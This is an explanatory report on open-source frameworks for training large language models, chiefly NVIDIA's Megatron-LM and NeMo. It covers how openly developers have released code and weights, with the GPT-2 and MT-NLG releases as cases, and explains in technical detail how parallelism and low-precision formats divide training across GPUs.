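# Open-source frameworks for training large language models, and how openly to release training code and model weights

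## What a training framework is and what can be released

A training framework is software that splits a language model and its training text across many processors and runs the training on them. Two of the best known, Megatron-LM and NeMo, come from NVIDIA, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the world's AI training. Anyone can download both. The developer of a model trained with such a framework decides separately whether to release the model.

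A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. These words and fragments are called tokens. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation is almost entirely multiplication and addition, and the numbers the program multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. A model can have 1.5 billion of them.

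A model's weights start as random numbers. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) drew them from a narrow normal distribution centred on zero. The training software then feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

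The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which uses a large body of general text. OpenAI pretrained GPT-2 solely to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). A model at this stage continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, a later and shorter stage, shapes the model's behaviour and skills. For instance, it can train the model on good answers to questions so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and outsiders can do it too if they have the weights. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon product reviews, and the model then wrote reviews for a given star rating and type of product.

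Large models need special software to divide training among many processors, because a single processor is too slow and has too little memory. Training stores several numbers for every weight, since the usual methods keep a running record of each weight's past corrections. Shoeybi and colleagues at NVIDIA could fit a model with 1.2 billion parameters on one GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. To train a model with 8.3 billion parameters, they split the large multiplications in each copy across eight GPUs and ran 64 copies in parallel on different text. This took 512 GPUs 9.2 days. One GPU would have needed nearly ten years to do the same computation at the speed it reached working alone.

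The framework splits the model and keeps the copies synchronized, and Megatron-LM began as the code for that project. It now consists of a library of building blocks, training scripts, examples and tools, according to NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*. Users supply their own text. They can also run the framework just to test its speed. An older version of the project's introductory page, in a copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, reports speed tests on models of up to a trillion parameters, spread over 3,072 GPUs, which NVIDIA never trained to completion.

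### The parts a developer can publish

A finished training project leaves behind several things, and a developer can publish any of them without the others.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework code | The software that runs the training | Train a new model, given processors and text; inspect or change the method |
| Training recipe | The settings, data mixture and schedule of one particular run | Attempt the same run again, or borrow its choices and skip much trial and error |
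| Training data | The text the model learned from | See what went in, including private material or leaked test questions; train another model on it |
| Weights | The numbers at the end of training | Run the model on one's own machines, fine-tune it, study its insides |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights and training state saved along the way | Watch an ability develop; resume training from the middle |
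| Evaluation results | Scores on tests | Compare models, or check whether a repeat of the run succeeded |

The weights save an outsider the most work. The older Megatron-LM page lists four steps: preparing the text, pretraining, fine-tuning if the task needs it, and then testing the model or generating text with it. A user who downloads pretrained weights can skip the first two, which include nearly all the expense for a large model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, says people then generate text with the model as it is, train it further towards a style, or build a system for one task with less data and computing power than starting from scratch would take. Researchers also examine the model's internal activity for knowledge and biases.

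A model's performance can depend heavily on the recipe, which is easy to overlook because it looks like a detail of the code. For example, an outsider with only NVIDIA's framework would not have known which text to use for training. In August 2019 NVIDIA reported training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 37 gigabytes of web text. After about six passes the model began to overfit, memorising its training text at the expense of predicting new text. It reached a perplexity of 17.41 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). By September the team had a collection of 174 gigabytes, and a model of the same size scored 10.81.

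Shoeybi and colleagues published their training recipe, including the number of steps (300,000), the amount of text in each step, the size of the corrections to the model's weights, and how that size shrank over time. They also named their four data collections, which included Wikipedia and a set of news articles, and described how they removed duplicates and very short documents. A reader could assemble a similar dataset from that description but would be unlikely to match it exactly, since web pages change and disappear.

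Some of the combinations have common names. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, uses "open weights" for models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and keeps "open source" for models whose weights, training data and code are all released. In this report, the first kind are open-weight models and the second are fully open models. Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, and OLMo is fully open. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one that outsiders can use only through a service.

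### GPT-2 in four steps

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, test scores, the weights of a much smaller version and the code for generating text with them. OpenAI said it worried that people would use the large model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the next day, called the decision unusual for a field that normally shares its trained models freely. He described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative; some thought OpenAI wanted publicity.

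In May OpenAI named its approach staged release, the publication of a family of models step by step, with time in between to look for harm. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, had come out in February. One of 355 million followed in May, one of 774 million in August, and the full model in November. (OpenAI's first posts give the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, and both sets of figures are still in use.)

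OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence. It shared the larger models with four research institutions, under a legal agreement or through a secured interface. One partner, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and it took the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also monitored public forums, where it saw people discuss misuse but found no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. That finding is more reliable for amateurs than for governments or organised criminals, whose work Solaiman and colleagues conceded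 is much harder to observe.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had expected replication, and had hoped only to limit the number of groups that would do it at first and to gain time for discussion. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

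A developer who releases a model in stages also has to keep the unreleased parts from leaking. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 its developer, Stability AI, let people use the model on hosted machines and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### NVIDIA publishes the code for a larger model

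In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the weights of its 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, NVIDIA announced a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many. NVIDIA called it GPT-2 8B and described it as the largest model of its kind yet trained. In the September version, it beat GPT-2 at predicting the last word of a passage, with 66.5 per cent accuracy against 63.2. NVIDIA wrote about speed and accuracy, did not mention misuse, and directed readers to a public repository with the code. On its research page, *MegatronLM*, the team wrote that it was opening the work so that others could reproduce and extend it.

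NVIDIA appears never to have published the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model. In the paper's abstract, Shoeybi and colleagues said that they were releasing the training and evaluation code and the weights of "our smaller portable model". An early revision of the repository's front page, made by Shoeybi, lists two models for download, each with 345 million parameters. One is in the style of GPT-2 and the other in the style of BERT, a Google model for analysing text. The copy at Ecosyste.ms, from several years later, lists the same two, and the present front page lists no trained models. NVIDIA's download page for the GPT-2-style model, *Megatron-LM GPT2 345M*, lists 24 layers and 345 million parameters, about a twenty-fourth as many parameters as the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

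The team gave no reason for stopping there. The word "portable" suggests the reason was practical, since a model of 345 million parameters runs on a single GPU and one of 8.3 billion was awkward for almost anyone to use in 2019. Only an organisation with hundreds of spare GPUs could use the code to build a model that large. Someone with one machine could run or fine-tune the small model, or train another small one from scratch.

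By the end of 2019, OpenAI and NVIDIA had each made separate decisions about releasing their code and their weights. Outsiders could run OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model but had only a sample of its training text. They could study and reuse NVIDIA's full training method but could not run the 8.3-billion-parameter model it produced.

### An untrained model with 530 billion parameters

Two years later, NVIDIA offered customers an untrained language model. In October 2021, NVIDIA and Microsoft had jointly announced a language model with 530 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* presented it as the largest and most powerful of its type to date. In November, NVIDIA said that businesses could now get the model and train it in new subjects and languages. Kari Briski, an NVIDIA vice president, told VentureBeat (2021) that the offer included "scripts,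 code, and 530B untrained model".

An untrained model is a design that specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. Its 530 billion weights still have their random starting values, so running it would produce gibberish. To get something like the model in the announcement, a customer had to repeat the pretraining, which had taken NVIDIA and Microsoft six weeks on 560 servers with eight GPUs each. VentureBeat put the cost of that run in the millions of dollars and the starting price of one such server at $199,000, so 560 of them would have cost more than $110 million. Briski pointed out that customers could begin with smaller models and work upwards. The software was not yet open to everyone either, as NVIDIA asked customers to sign up for early access to the NeMo framework.

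NVIDIA kept the trained model for its own use. In *MT-NLG*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user praised the framework and asked whether the full model would ever be available, saying it would be a tremendous head start. A staff member referred the user to another forum, then back to the original announcement.

In 2022 NVIDIA began letting developers adapt its trained models through a cloud service while it kept the weights. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Launches Large Language Model Cloud Services* (2022) reported that developers could adapt models of 3 billion to 530 billion parameters with their own data in minutes or hours, whereas training from scratch would take weeks or months. NVIDIA also promised that checkpoints would soon be available as downloads or through the service, but didn't say which sizes would come in which form. One checkpoint that NVIDIA released as a free download is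 *nemo-megatron-gpt-1.3B*, a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution.

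## Dividing one model over many processors

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the bytes needed for the usual combination of mixed-precision arithmetic and the Adam optimizer. In mixed precision, the GPU does most of the multiplication with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small corrections to them are not lost to rounding. Each weight has a gradient, a number that shows which way and how strongly to change the weight to reduce the model's error. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into corrections. Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance).

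| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three entries, 12 bytes in all, make up the optimizer state. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights occupy only 3 gigabytes (GB), but training them takes at least 24 GB. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 terabytes, which would fill 14 GPUs of 80 GB each before they processed any text.

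Processing the training text takes additional memory. Training on a passage begins with a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions layer by layer, and continues with a backward pass, which computes the gradients from the last layer to the first. The backward pass needs many of the forward pass's intermediate results, known as activations, so the GPU has to store them or compute them again. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, gives figures for Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters. With gradients stored in 32 bits, training takes 18 bytes per parameter, or 7.3 terabytes in total, before activations. Activations for passages of 8,000 tokens add 5.6 terabytes.

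Frameworks can combine several methods of dividing the work. To train a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, in servers of eight, a framework might split every layer over 8 GPUs, split the stack of layers into 4 stages, and run 16 copies of the result on different text. This uses all 512 GPUs (8 × 4 × 16). Each copy occupies 32 GPUs, so one GPU holds about 2.19 billion parameters, whose weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 35 GB.

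### Data parallelism and sharding

The 16 copies use data parallelism, the simplest scheme. Every copy starts a step with the same weights and processes its own share of the batch, the passages the model learns from in that step. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same correction to their weights.

The GPUs average their gradients with an all-reduce, which adds up arrays from several GPUs and gives each GPU the total. It usually has two halves. In the first, a reduce-scatter, each GPU ends up with the finished sum for one slice of the array. In the second, an all-gather, the GPUs share their slices until every GPU has the whole array. If a model has Ψ parameters, each GPU sends about Ψ numbers in each half, or 2Ψ per step. Because this happens only once per step, it takes up little of the training time when each GPU has plenty of text to process, but it becomes a bottleneck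 when each GPU's share of the batch is small.

Plain data parallelism also saves no memory, since every copy of the model is complete, and it cannot use more GPUs than there are passages in the batch. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, note that OpenAI trained GPT-3 with batches of 1,536 passages but used roughly 10,000 GPUs. A larger batch would allow more copies, but beyond a certain size it slows learning.

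Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed that the copies store the same optimizer state many times over. Their method, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer or ZeRO, shards it, meaning that each GPU keeps only a slice. It has three stages, which build on one another. With N copies, they work as follows:

1. Each GPU keeps the optimizer state for one Nth of the weights and corrects only those. An all-gather then distributes the corrected weights. Memory per parameter falls from 16 bytes to 4 + 12/N.
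2. Each GPU also keeps only the gradients for its own slice. A reduce-scatter delivers them, and memory falls to 2 + 14/N bytes.
3. Each GPU also keeps only its own slice of the weights. Before a layer runs, the GPUs gather that layer's weights, use them and discard them, and they gather them again for the backward pass. Memory falls to 16/N bytes.

The first two stages send no more data than ordinary data parallelism. They run the two halves of the all-reduce separately and update the weights in between, so each GPU still sends 2Ψ numbers. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes the first stage the same way. The third stage, also called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), gathers the weights twice and combines the gradients once, so each GPU sends 3Ψ numbers, or 50% more.

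In the 512-GPU example, sharding the optimizer state over the 16 copies cuts the 35 GB on each GPU to 2.19 × (4 + 12/16), or about 10.4 GB. Sharding the gradients too would cut it to 6.3 GB, and also sharding the parameters would cut it to 2.2 GB.

ZeRO's third stage could in principle replace all other ways of splitting a model, because with enough GPUs each slice can be as small as needed. Narayanan and colleagues tested this on a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, keeping the batch fixed while they added GPUs. On 384 GPUs, the third stage reached 144 teraFLOPS per GPU (a teraFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations a second), close to the 153 of their own combination of methods. On 1,536 GPUs it fell to 44, against 141, because each GPU still has to receive the entire model while its share of the text shrinks. The test was somewhat unfavourable to ZeRO, because the team ran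 it without also splitting the layers, and they acknowledged that combining the two might help.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs, which work on the same tokens at once. It was the main contribution of the 2019 Megatron-LM paper by Shoeybi and colleagues, which applied it to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each transformer layer has two blocks. The attention block lets each token draw information from earlier ones, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately with two large matrices.

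Let X be the input to the feed-forward block, with one row per token. The block multiplies X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B:

Y = GeLU(XA)

Z = YB

To use two GPUs, Shoeybi and colleagues cut A by columns into A₁ and A₂. Both GPUs receive all of X. The first computes XA₁ and the second XA₂. Each column of a matrix product depends on only one column of the second matrix, so every number that a GPU computes here is a finished entry of XA. It can apply GeLU straight away:

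Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁)

Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂)

These are the left and right halves of Y. The team cut B by rows to match, with B₁ on top and B₂ below, and by the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

Each GPU computes one of the two terms from numbers it already has. A single all-reduce adds the terms and gives both GPUs the complete Z.

The opposite order does not work as well. If the first matrix is cut by rows, X has to be cut by columns, and XA = X₁A₁ + X₂A₂. Each GPU then has only part of the sum for every entry. GeLU is nonlinear, so the GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. For example, if the two parts of an entry are 1 and −1, the correct result is GeLU(0) = 0, but applying GeLU before adding gives 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. The GPUs would therefore have to complete the sum with an all-reduce before GeLU, in the middle of the block.

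In the backward pass, each GPU has one part of the gradient for X, and another all-reduce adds the parts. Attention is even easier to divide because it consists of several independent "heads", each with its own small matrices. Each GPU takes some of the heads and, as with B, a block of rows from the matrix that combines their outputs. A whole layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

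These four all-reduces carry activations, which are large. Each covers bsh numbers, where b is the number of passages a GPU handles at a time, s is the number of tokens in each passage, and h is the number of values representing each token. Narayanan and colleagues calculate the traffic for t GPUs as 8bsh(t − 1)/t numbers per GPU for each layer. The GPUs usually have to wait for each all-reduce to finish because the next calculation needs its result.

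This makes tensor parallelism practical inside a server and slow beyond it. The machines in the 2019 paper moved 300 GB a second between GPUs in the same server and 100 GB a second between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers with Megatron-LM, each GPU ran at about 5 teraFLOPS, less than 5 per cent of its peak. Even within a server, splitting a model too finely is wasteful, because GPUs are less efficient on small matrices. Shoeybi and colleagues split a 1.2-billion-parameter model over eight GPUs without enlarging the batch, and it trained only 2.98 times as fast as on one.

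### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers instead. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, the first group of GPUs can hold layers 1 to 20, the second 21 to 40, and so on. Each group, or stage, sends activations to the next stage in the forward pass, and gradients return in the backward pass. At each boundary between stages, a GPU sends only bsh numbers to one other GPU, so pipeline parallelism works well over the slower links between servers.

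The drawback is idle time. If a batch went through in one piece, three of the four stages would always be waiting. The framework therefore splits the batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another, so that the stages can work on different micro-batches at the same time. But the weights have to stay the same until every micro-batch has finished, so some stages still wait while the pipeline empties at the end of each step and refills at the start of the next.

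The loss is easy to calculate. Let there be p stages and m micro-batches, and let one stage take a time f for the forward pass of a micro-batch and g for the backward pass. With no waiting, each stage would work for m(f + g). The last stage, however, can't start until the first micro-batch has passed through the p − 1 stages before it, and at the end of the step it waits while the final gradients travel back through them. Every stage loses (p − 1)(f + g) in total, though at different moments. As a fraction of the useful working time, the idle time is

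(p − 1)/m

With 4 stages and 64 micro-batches it is 3/64, or 4.7 per cent. With only 4 micro-batches it would be 75 per cent.

Each copy's number of micro-batches depends on the batch size and the number of copies. If each micro-batch is a single passage, 16 copies with 64 micro-batches each make a batch of 1,024 passages. Doubling the GPUs to run 32 copies with the same batch would leave each copy with 32 micro-batches and raise the idle time to 9.4 per cent. With 64 copies, it would be almost 19 per cent. This is one reason adding GPUs to a job brings diminishing returns.

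The order of forward and backward passes also affects memory use. GPipe, an earlier system, ran all the forward passes before any backward pass, so each stage had to store activations for all m micro-batches. Narayanan and colleagues used a schedule in which each stage alternates between one forward and one backward pass once the pipeline is full. The idle time is the same, but each stage stores activations for at most p micro-batches.

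They also shortened the idle time by giving each GPU several smaller groups of layers instead of one long run, for example layers 1 to 10 and 41 to 50. With v groups per GPU, the pipeline fills v times as quickly and the idle time drops to (p − 1)/(vm), which is 2.3 per cent in the example with two groups, but the stages exchange v times as much data. In their tests this raised throughput by up to 10 per cent, and the gain shrank as batches grew.

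### Sequence and context parallelism

Pipeline and tensor parallelism only partly reduce the memory each GPU needs for activations. The early stages of a pipeline store activations for several micro-batches at once, which cancels much of the memory they save by having fewer layers. Tensor parallelism divides the activations inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, but each GPU still stores the full activations between those blocks. Each GPU also repeats the same operations there: layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers for each token, and dropout, which sets some of them to zero at random.

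Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out the cost in bytes. With a attention heads, one layer of a GPT-style model stores

sbh(34 + 5as/h)

Tensor parallelism over t GPUs reduces this to sbh(10 + 24/t + 5as/(ht)). Every GPU duplicates the 10 term, which is the largest apart from the attention term when there are eight GPUs.

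Layer normalisation and dropout treat each token separately, so the team split these parts by token, a method they call sequence parallelism. Each GPU normalises its own share of the tokens. An all-gather then assembles the full set for the matrix multiplication, and a reduce-scatter afterwards adds the partial results and splits them by token again. Together these two operations make up the all-reduce that tensor parallelism already needed, so the basic traffic stays the same. All of the activation memory now falls by a factor of t. The GPUs must gather some activations again in the backward pass, but they can do this while computing something else.

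The term 5as/h comes from attention, which compares every token with every other. It can be larger than the rest combined, but the activations it counts take little computation to recreate. Korthikanti and colleagues therefore discarded them and kept most other activations. The usual practice had been to discard almost all activations and run each layer again in the backward pass, which made their training runs 30 to 40 per cent longer. The two changes together cut activation memory by a factor of five and removed over 90 per cent of the extra time.

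Context parallelism divides the passage for the whole layer, including attention. Each GPU has a chunk of consecutive tokens. Most calculations need no communication between GPUs, but in attention a token may need information from any earlier chunk. The GPUs can pass this information in a ring while they compute, or briefly regroup the data so that each has the whole passage for some of the attention heads. Context parallelism does not reduce the memory needed for weights.

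Context parallelism, which splits a passage across GPUs, suits long passages. In the model that Yan and colleagues studied, attention accounts for 69 per cent of the arithmetic at 64,000 tokens, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for short passages. They recommend context parallelism from about 8,000 tokens, with chunks of roughly 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per GPU. Below 4,000 tokens, communication between GPUs usually takes more time than the split saves.

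### The 512-GPU layout in numbers

These formulas give a rough budget for the 70-billion-parameter example. Assume 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token, 64 attention heads, and passages of 4,096 tokens that each form one micro-batch. A GPU in a middle stage of the pipeline sends roughly the following in every step:

| Scheme | What the GPU sends | Amount per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 GPUs | Activations and their gradients, four times per layer and micro-batch | 600 GB |
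| Pipeline, 4 stages | Activations forward and gradients back, once per micro-batch | 8.6 GB |
| Data, 16 copies | Gradients or corrected weights, once per step | 8.2 GB |

Tensor parallelism accounts for about 97 per cent of the traffic, so it belongs inside the server. Sending 600 GB between servers would take 12 seconds at 50 GB a second, the link speed Yan and colleagues use. The arithmetic for the whole step would take about 9 seconds if each GPU sustained 400 teraFLOPS.

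The job also fits in memory. With sequence parallelism and recomputed attention, the first stage stores about 11 GB of activations. Weights, gradients and optimizer state add 10.4 GB, for a total of about 22 GB on a GPU that may have 80. Without those two measures, the activations alone would take about 89 GB and would not fit. The spare memory suggests that a team should try two pipeline stages, or none, and run more copies of the model. Yan and colleagues recommend splitting the model as little as memory allows and using the remaining GPUs for data parallelism.

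Narayanan and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion by experiment. They tried different combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism on 64 GPUs with a 162-billion-parameter model, and training was fastest when tensor parallelism covered exactly one eight-GPU server and the pipeline ran between servers. Across their experiments, a poor combination could halve the speed. They didn't automate the search, so users of the code had to choose a combination themselves.

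### Results from 2019 to 2022

The 2019 paper used only tensor and data parallelism, splitting each of 64 copies of the model over 8 GPUs. Its 8.3-billion-parameter model ran at 15.1 petaFLOPS (15,100 teraFLOPS) on 512 V100 GPUs, while a 1.2-billion-parameter model on one GPU reached 39 teraFLOPS. From this comparison, Shoeybi and colleagues reported a scaling efficiency of 76 per cent, meaning that each of the 512 GPUs ran about three-quarters as fast as the single GPU. In their detailed scaling test, a version with more attention heads reached 74 per cent. The single GPU reached only 30 per cent of its theoretical peak, so the full job reached less than a quarter of the peak for 512 GPUs.

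They expected the method to reach its limit at about 16 billion parameters, the most that would fit in one 16-GPU server, and suggested adding a pipeline between servers. Narayanan and colleagues did so two years later. They divided a 530-billion-parameter model into 8 tensor slices and 35 pipeline stages, so that one copy took 280 GPUs and each stage had three of the 105 layers. Nine copies ran on 2,520 A100 GPUs at 163 teraFLOPS per GPU, 52 per cent of peak. A trillion-parameter model ran at the same speed per GPU on 3,072 GPUs. These were speed tests, but NVIDIA and Microsoft used the same division to train Megatron-Turing NLG, the 530-billion-parameter model they announced in October 2021.

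A pipeline of 35 stages needs a very large batch to limit idle time. The speed test used 2,520 passages per batch, which gives each copy of the model 280 micro-batches if each micro-batch is one passage. The idle time would still be 34/280, or 12 per cent, unless each GPU were given several groups of layers.

The 52 per cent figure includes the second forward pass that the GPUs ran to recover discarded activations. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) excludes this repeated work. Korthikanti and colleagues measured an MFU of 42.1 per cent for a model of the same size on 2,240 A100s with full recomputation. Their own method raised it to 54.2 per cent, making training 29 per cent faster on the same hardware. NVIDIA built both sets of improvements into Megatron-LM, so outsiders with enough GPUs could use them for free.

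### Expert parallelism

All of these results are for dense models, in which every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts. A small router scores each expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 of these experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 8 of them for each token. It has 685 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any given token.

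Using only some of a model's experts for each token saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may be sent to any of them. The model must still be spread over as many GPUs as its full size requires, but those GPUs do only about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of that size would require. Communication that could overlap with computation in a dense model therefore adds to the training time.

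Tensor parallelism would cut the already small expert matrices into slivers. Expert parallelism instead puts whole experts on different GPUs. With 256 experts over 64 GPUs, each GPU has four per layer. The steps are:

1. The router chooses the experts for each token.
2. The GPUs send every token to wherever its experts are, in an operation called an all-to-all, since any GPU may have tokens for any other.
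3. Each GPU runs its own experts on the tokens it receives.
4. A second all-to-all returns the results.

If a GPU starts with T tokens and each goes to K experts, it sends about TKh numbers each way, less the small share that stays on the same GPU. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 of these layers, so one forward pass has 116 exchanges. The exchanges become the bottleneck when the experts are spread over several servers. Yan and colleagues found that, before optimisation, the exchanges took 40 to 60 per cent of training time on H100 GPUs, which have fast links only within groups of eight. On the newer GB200 system, where fast links join 72 GPUs, they took about 20 per cent. Uneven routing also causes delays, because GPUs with few tokens wait for those with popular experts.

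One remedy is for each GPU to compute on one micro-batch while the tokens of another are in transit. Together with faster exchange software, this reduced the time the exchanges added on H100s to less than 5 per cent of training time.

The other remedy, Parallel Folding, lets attention and the experts group the same GPUs differently, as long as both use the same pipeline stages. Attention has large matrices and benefits from tensor and context parallelism, whereas the experts need neither. Older frameworks used one layout for both, in which expert parallelism had to fit inside the data-parallel group. Yan and colleagues give the example of 256 GPUs with tensor parallelism of 4, context 2, data 8 and pipeline 4. The older layout could spread the experts over at most 8 GPUs. With Parallel Folding, they can spread over all 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 GPUs in each pipeline stage.

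Folding also lets jobs run on fewer GPUs. A layout with 8-way context and 8-way expert parallelism used to need at least 64, but needs 8 with folding.

### Lower precision and the speeds of 2026

DeepSeek-V3 would need 199.5 GB of memory on each of 256 GPUs in 16-bit training, even with its experts spread over 64 GPUs and its layers split into a 4-stage pipeline. Activations account for 131 GB of that. Yan and colleagues used several measures to get the total below 80 GB. The one that added the least overhead was applying the router's scores earlier in the calculation, which gives the same result but saves 26 GB of stored values. Selective recomputation saved another 42 GB.

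Eight-bit numbers saved about 16 GB. They also speed up multiplication, but an 8-bit format has only 256 values. The software therefore divides an array into blocks and stores a scale factor for each block, so that a block of tiny numbers and a block of large ones can both use the format's full range. On H100s, NVIDIA recommends blocks of 128 by 128 for weights and strips of 128 numbers for activations. The newer Blackwell GPUs, which include the GB200 and GB300, have built-in support for MXFP8, a format with one scale factor for every 32 numbers.

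NVFP4 stores each number in only four bits, which can represent at most 16 values. It has a scale factor for every 16 numbers and another for the whole array. To keep training stable, NVIDIA also mixes some values together before rounding them, which spreads out extreme values, and rounds gradients up or down at random so that the errors don't all go in the same direction. In all these schemes, the most sensitive parts, including the router and the optimizer's 32-bit copy of the weights, stay in higher precision.

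Yan and colleagues tested the software by training DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model, in 16-bit (BF16) and 8-bit precision. All the runs below used passages of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | GPUs | Number format | TeraFLOPS per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | MXFP8 | 1,233 | 4,730 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | MXFP8 | 1,048 | 4,020 |
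| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 857 | 3,298 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit, in blocks | 368 | 1,412 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB300 | MXFP8 | 974 | 6,583 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | MXFP8 | 919 | 6,212 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 750 | 5,100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | BF16 | 320 | 2,132 |

On the GB200, going from 16 to 8 bits made both models about 22 per cent faster. That is well short of double, partly because attention and other operations stay in higher precision and converting the numbers takes time. Changing the hardware made a bigger difference: for DeepSeek-V3, a GB200 processed 2.8 times as many tokens as an H100 in the same time, and 256 GB200s processed about 70 per cent as many as 1,024 H100s.

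Real training runs may be slower because NVIDIA forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens, which removes the delays from uneven routing. It also tuned the settings for each test by hand, on its own hardware. But the figures are for version 0.16 of the software, and NVIDIA expects later versions to be faster.

NVIDIA published the layout for each test along with the code, which spares teams with the same machines much of the tuning, but the settings don't transfer well to different hardware. On GB200s, with 192 GB of memory each, DeepSeek-V3 ran without tensor parallelism and with a 4-stage pipeline. On 80 GB H100s, it needed 2-way tensor parallelism for attention, 8 stages and much more recomputation. The main problem on the H100s was keeping traffic between servers from delaying computation. On the GB200s, that traffic stayed on fast links, and the GPUs computed so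 quickly that the CPUs issuing their instructions could not keep up.

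## Choosing an open framework

Most teams start from an open framework rather than write the software for these schemes themselves. Their choice depends mainly on how many processors they have, who made them, and whether they want to train a new model or adapt an existing one. NVIDIA publishes the largest family of such software, and several of its competitors build on it.

### NVIDIA's software in late 2026

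Megatron Core is a library that splits a model across GPUs and runs the training computation. Developers build their own training programs from its parts. Megatron-LM was the name of the original 2019 project and now refers to a set of ready-made scripts that use the library. NVIDIA recommends these scripts for research teams and quick experiments. The latest version of Megatron Core, 0.20.1, came out on 19 November 2026, according to NVIDIA's *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026). A version with new features has come out about every two months this year.

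In December 2025 NVIDIA moved development of Megatron Core to GitHub. Its releases were already public, but now all development and automated testing are too, and NVIDIA invites outside contributions. New features can start in an experimental branch, and NVIDIA drops them if they aren't stable within six months.

The NeMo family covers the rest of the work. Its main parts are:

- **Megatron Bridge** converts checkpoints between Megatron's format and that of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models. It also has its own training loop and tested recipes. Version 0.6.0 came out on 19 August 2026.
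- **AutoModel** pretrains and fine-tunes models directly in the Hugging Face format, using the parallelism built into PyTorch, the programming library beneath most of these frameworks.
- **NeMo RL** handles post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. Version 0.6.0 dates from 30 April 2026.
- **NeMo Gym** supplies the tasks and the scoring for reinforcement learning.
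- **NeMo Curator** filters and prepares training data.

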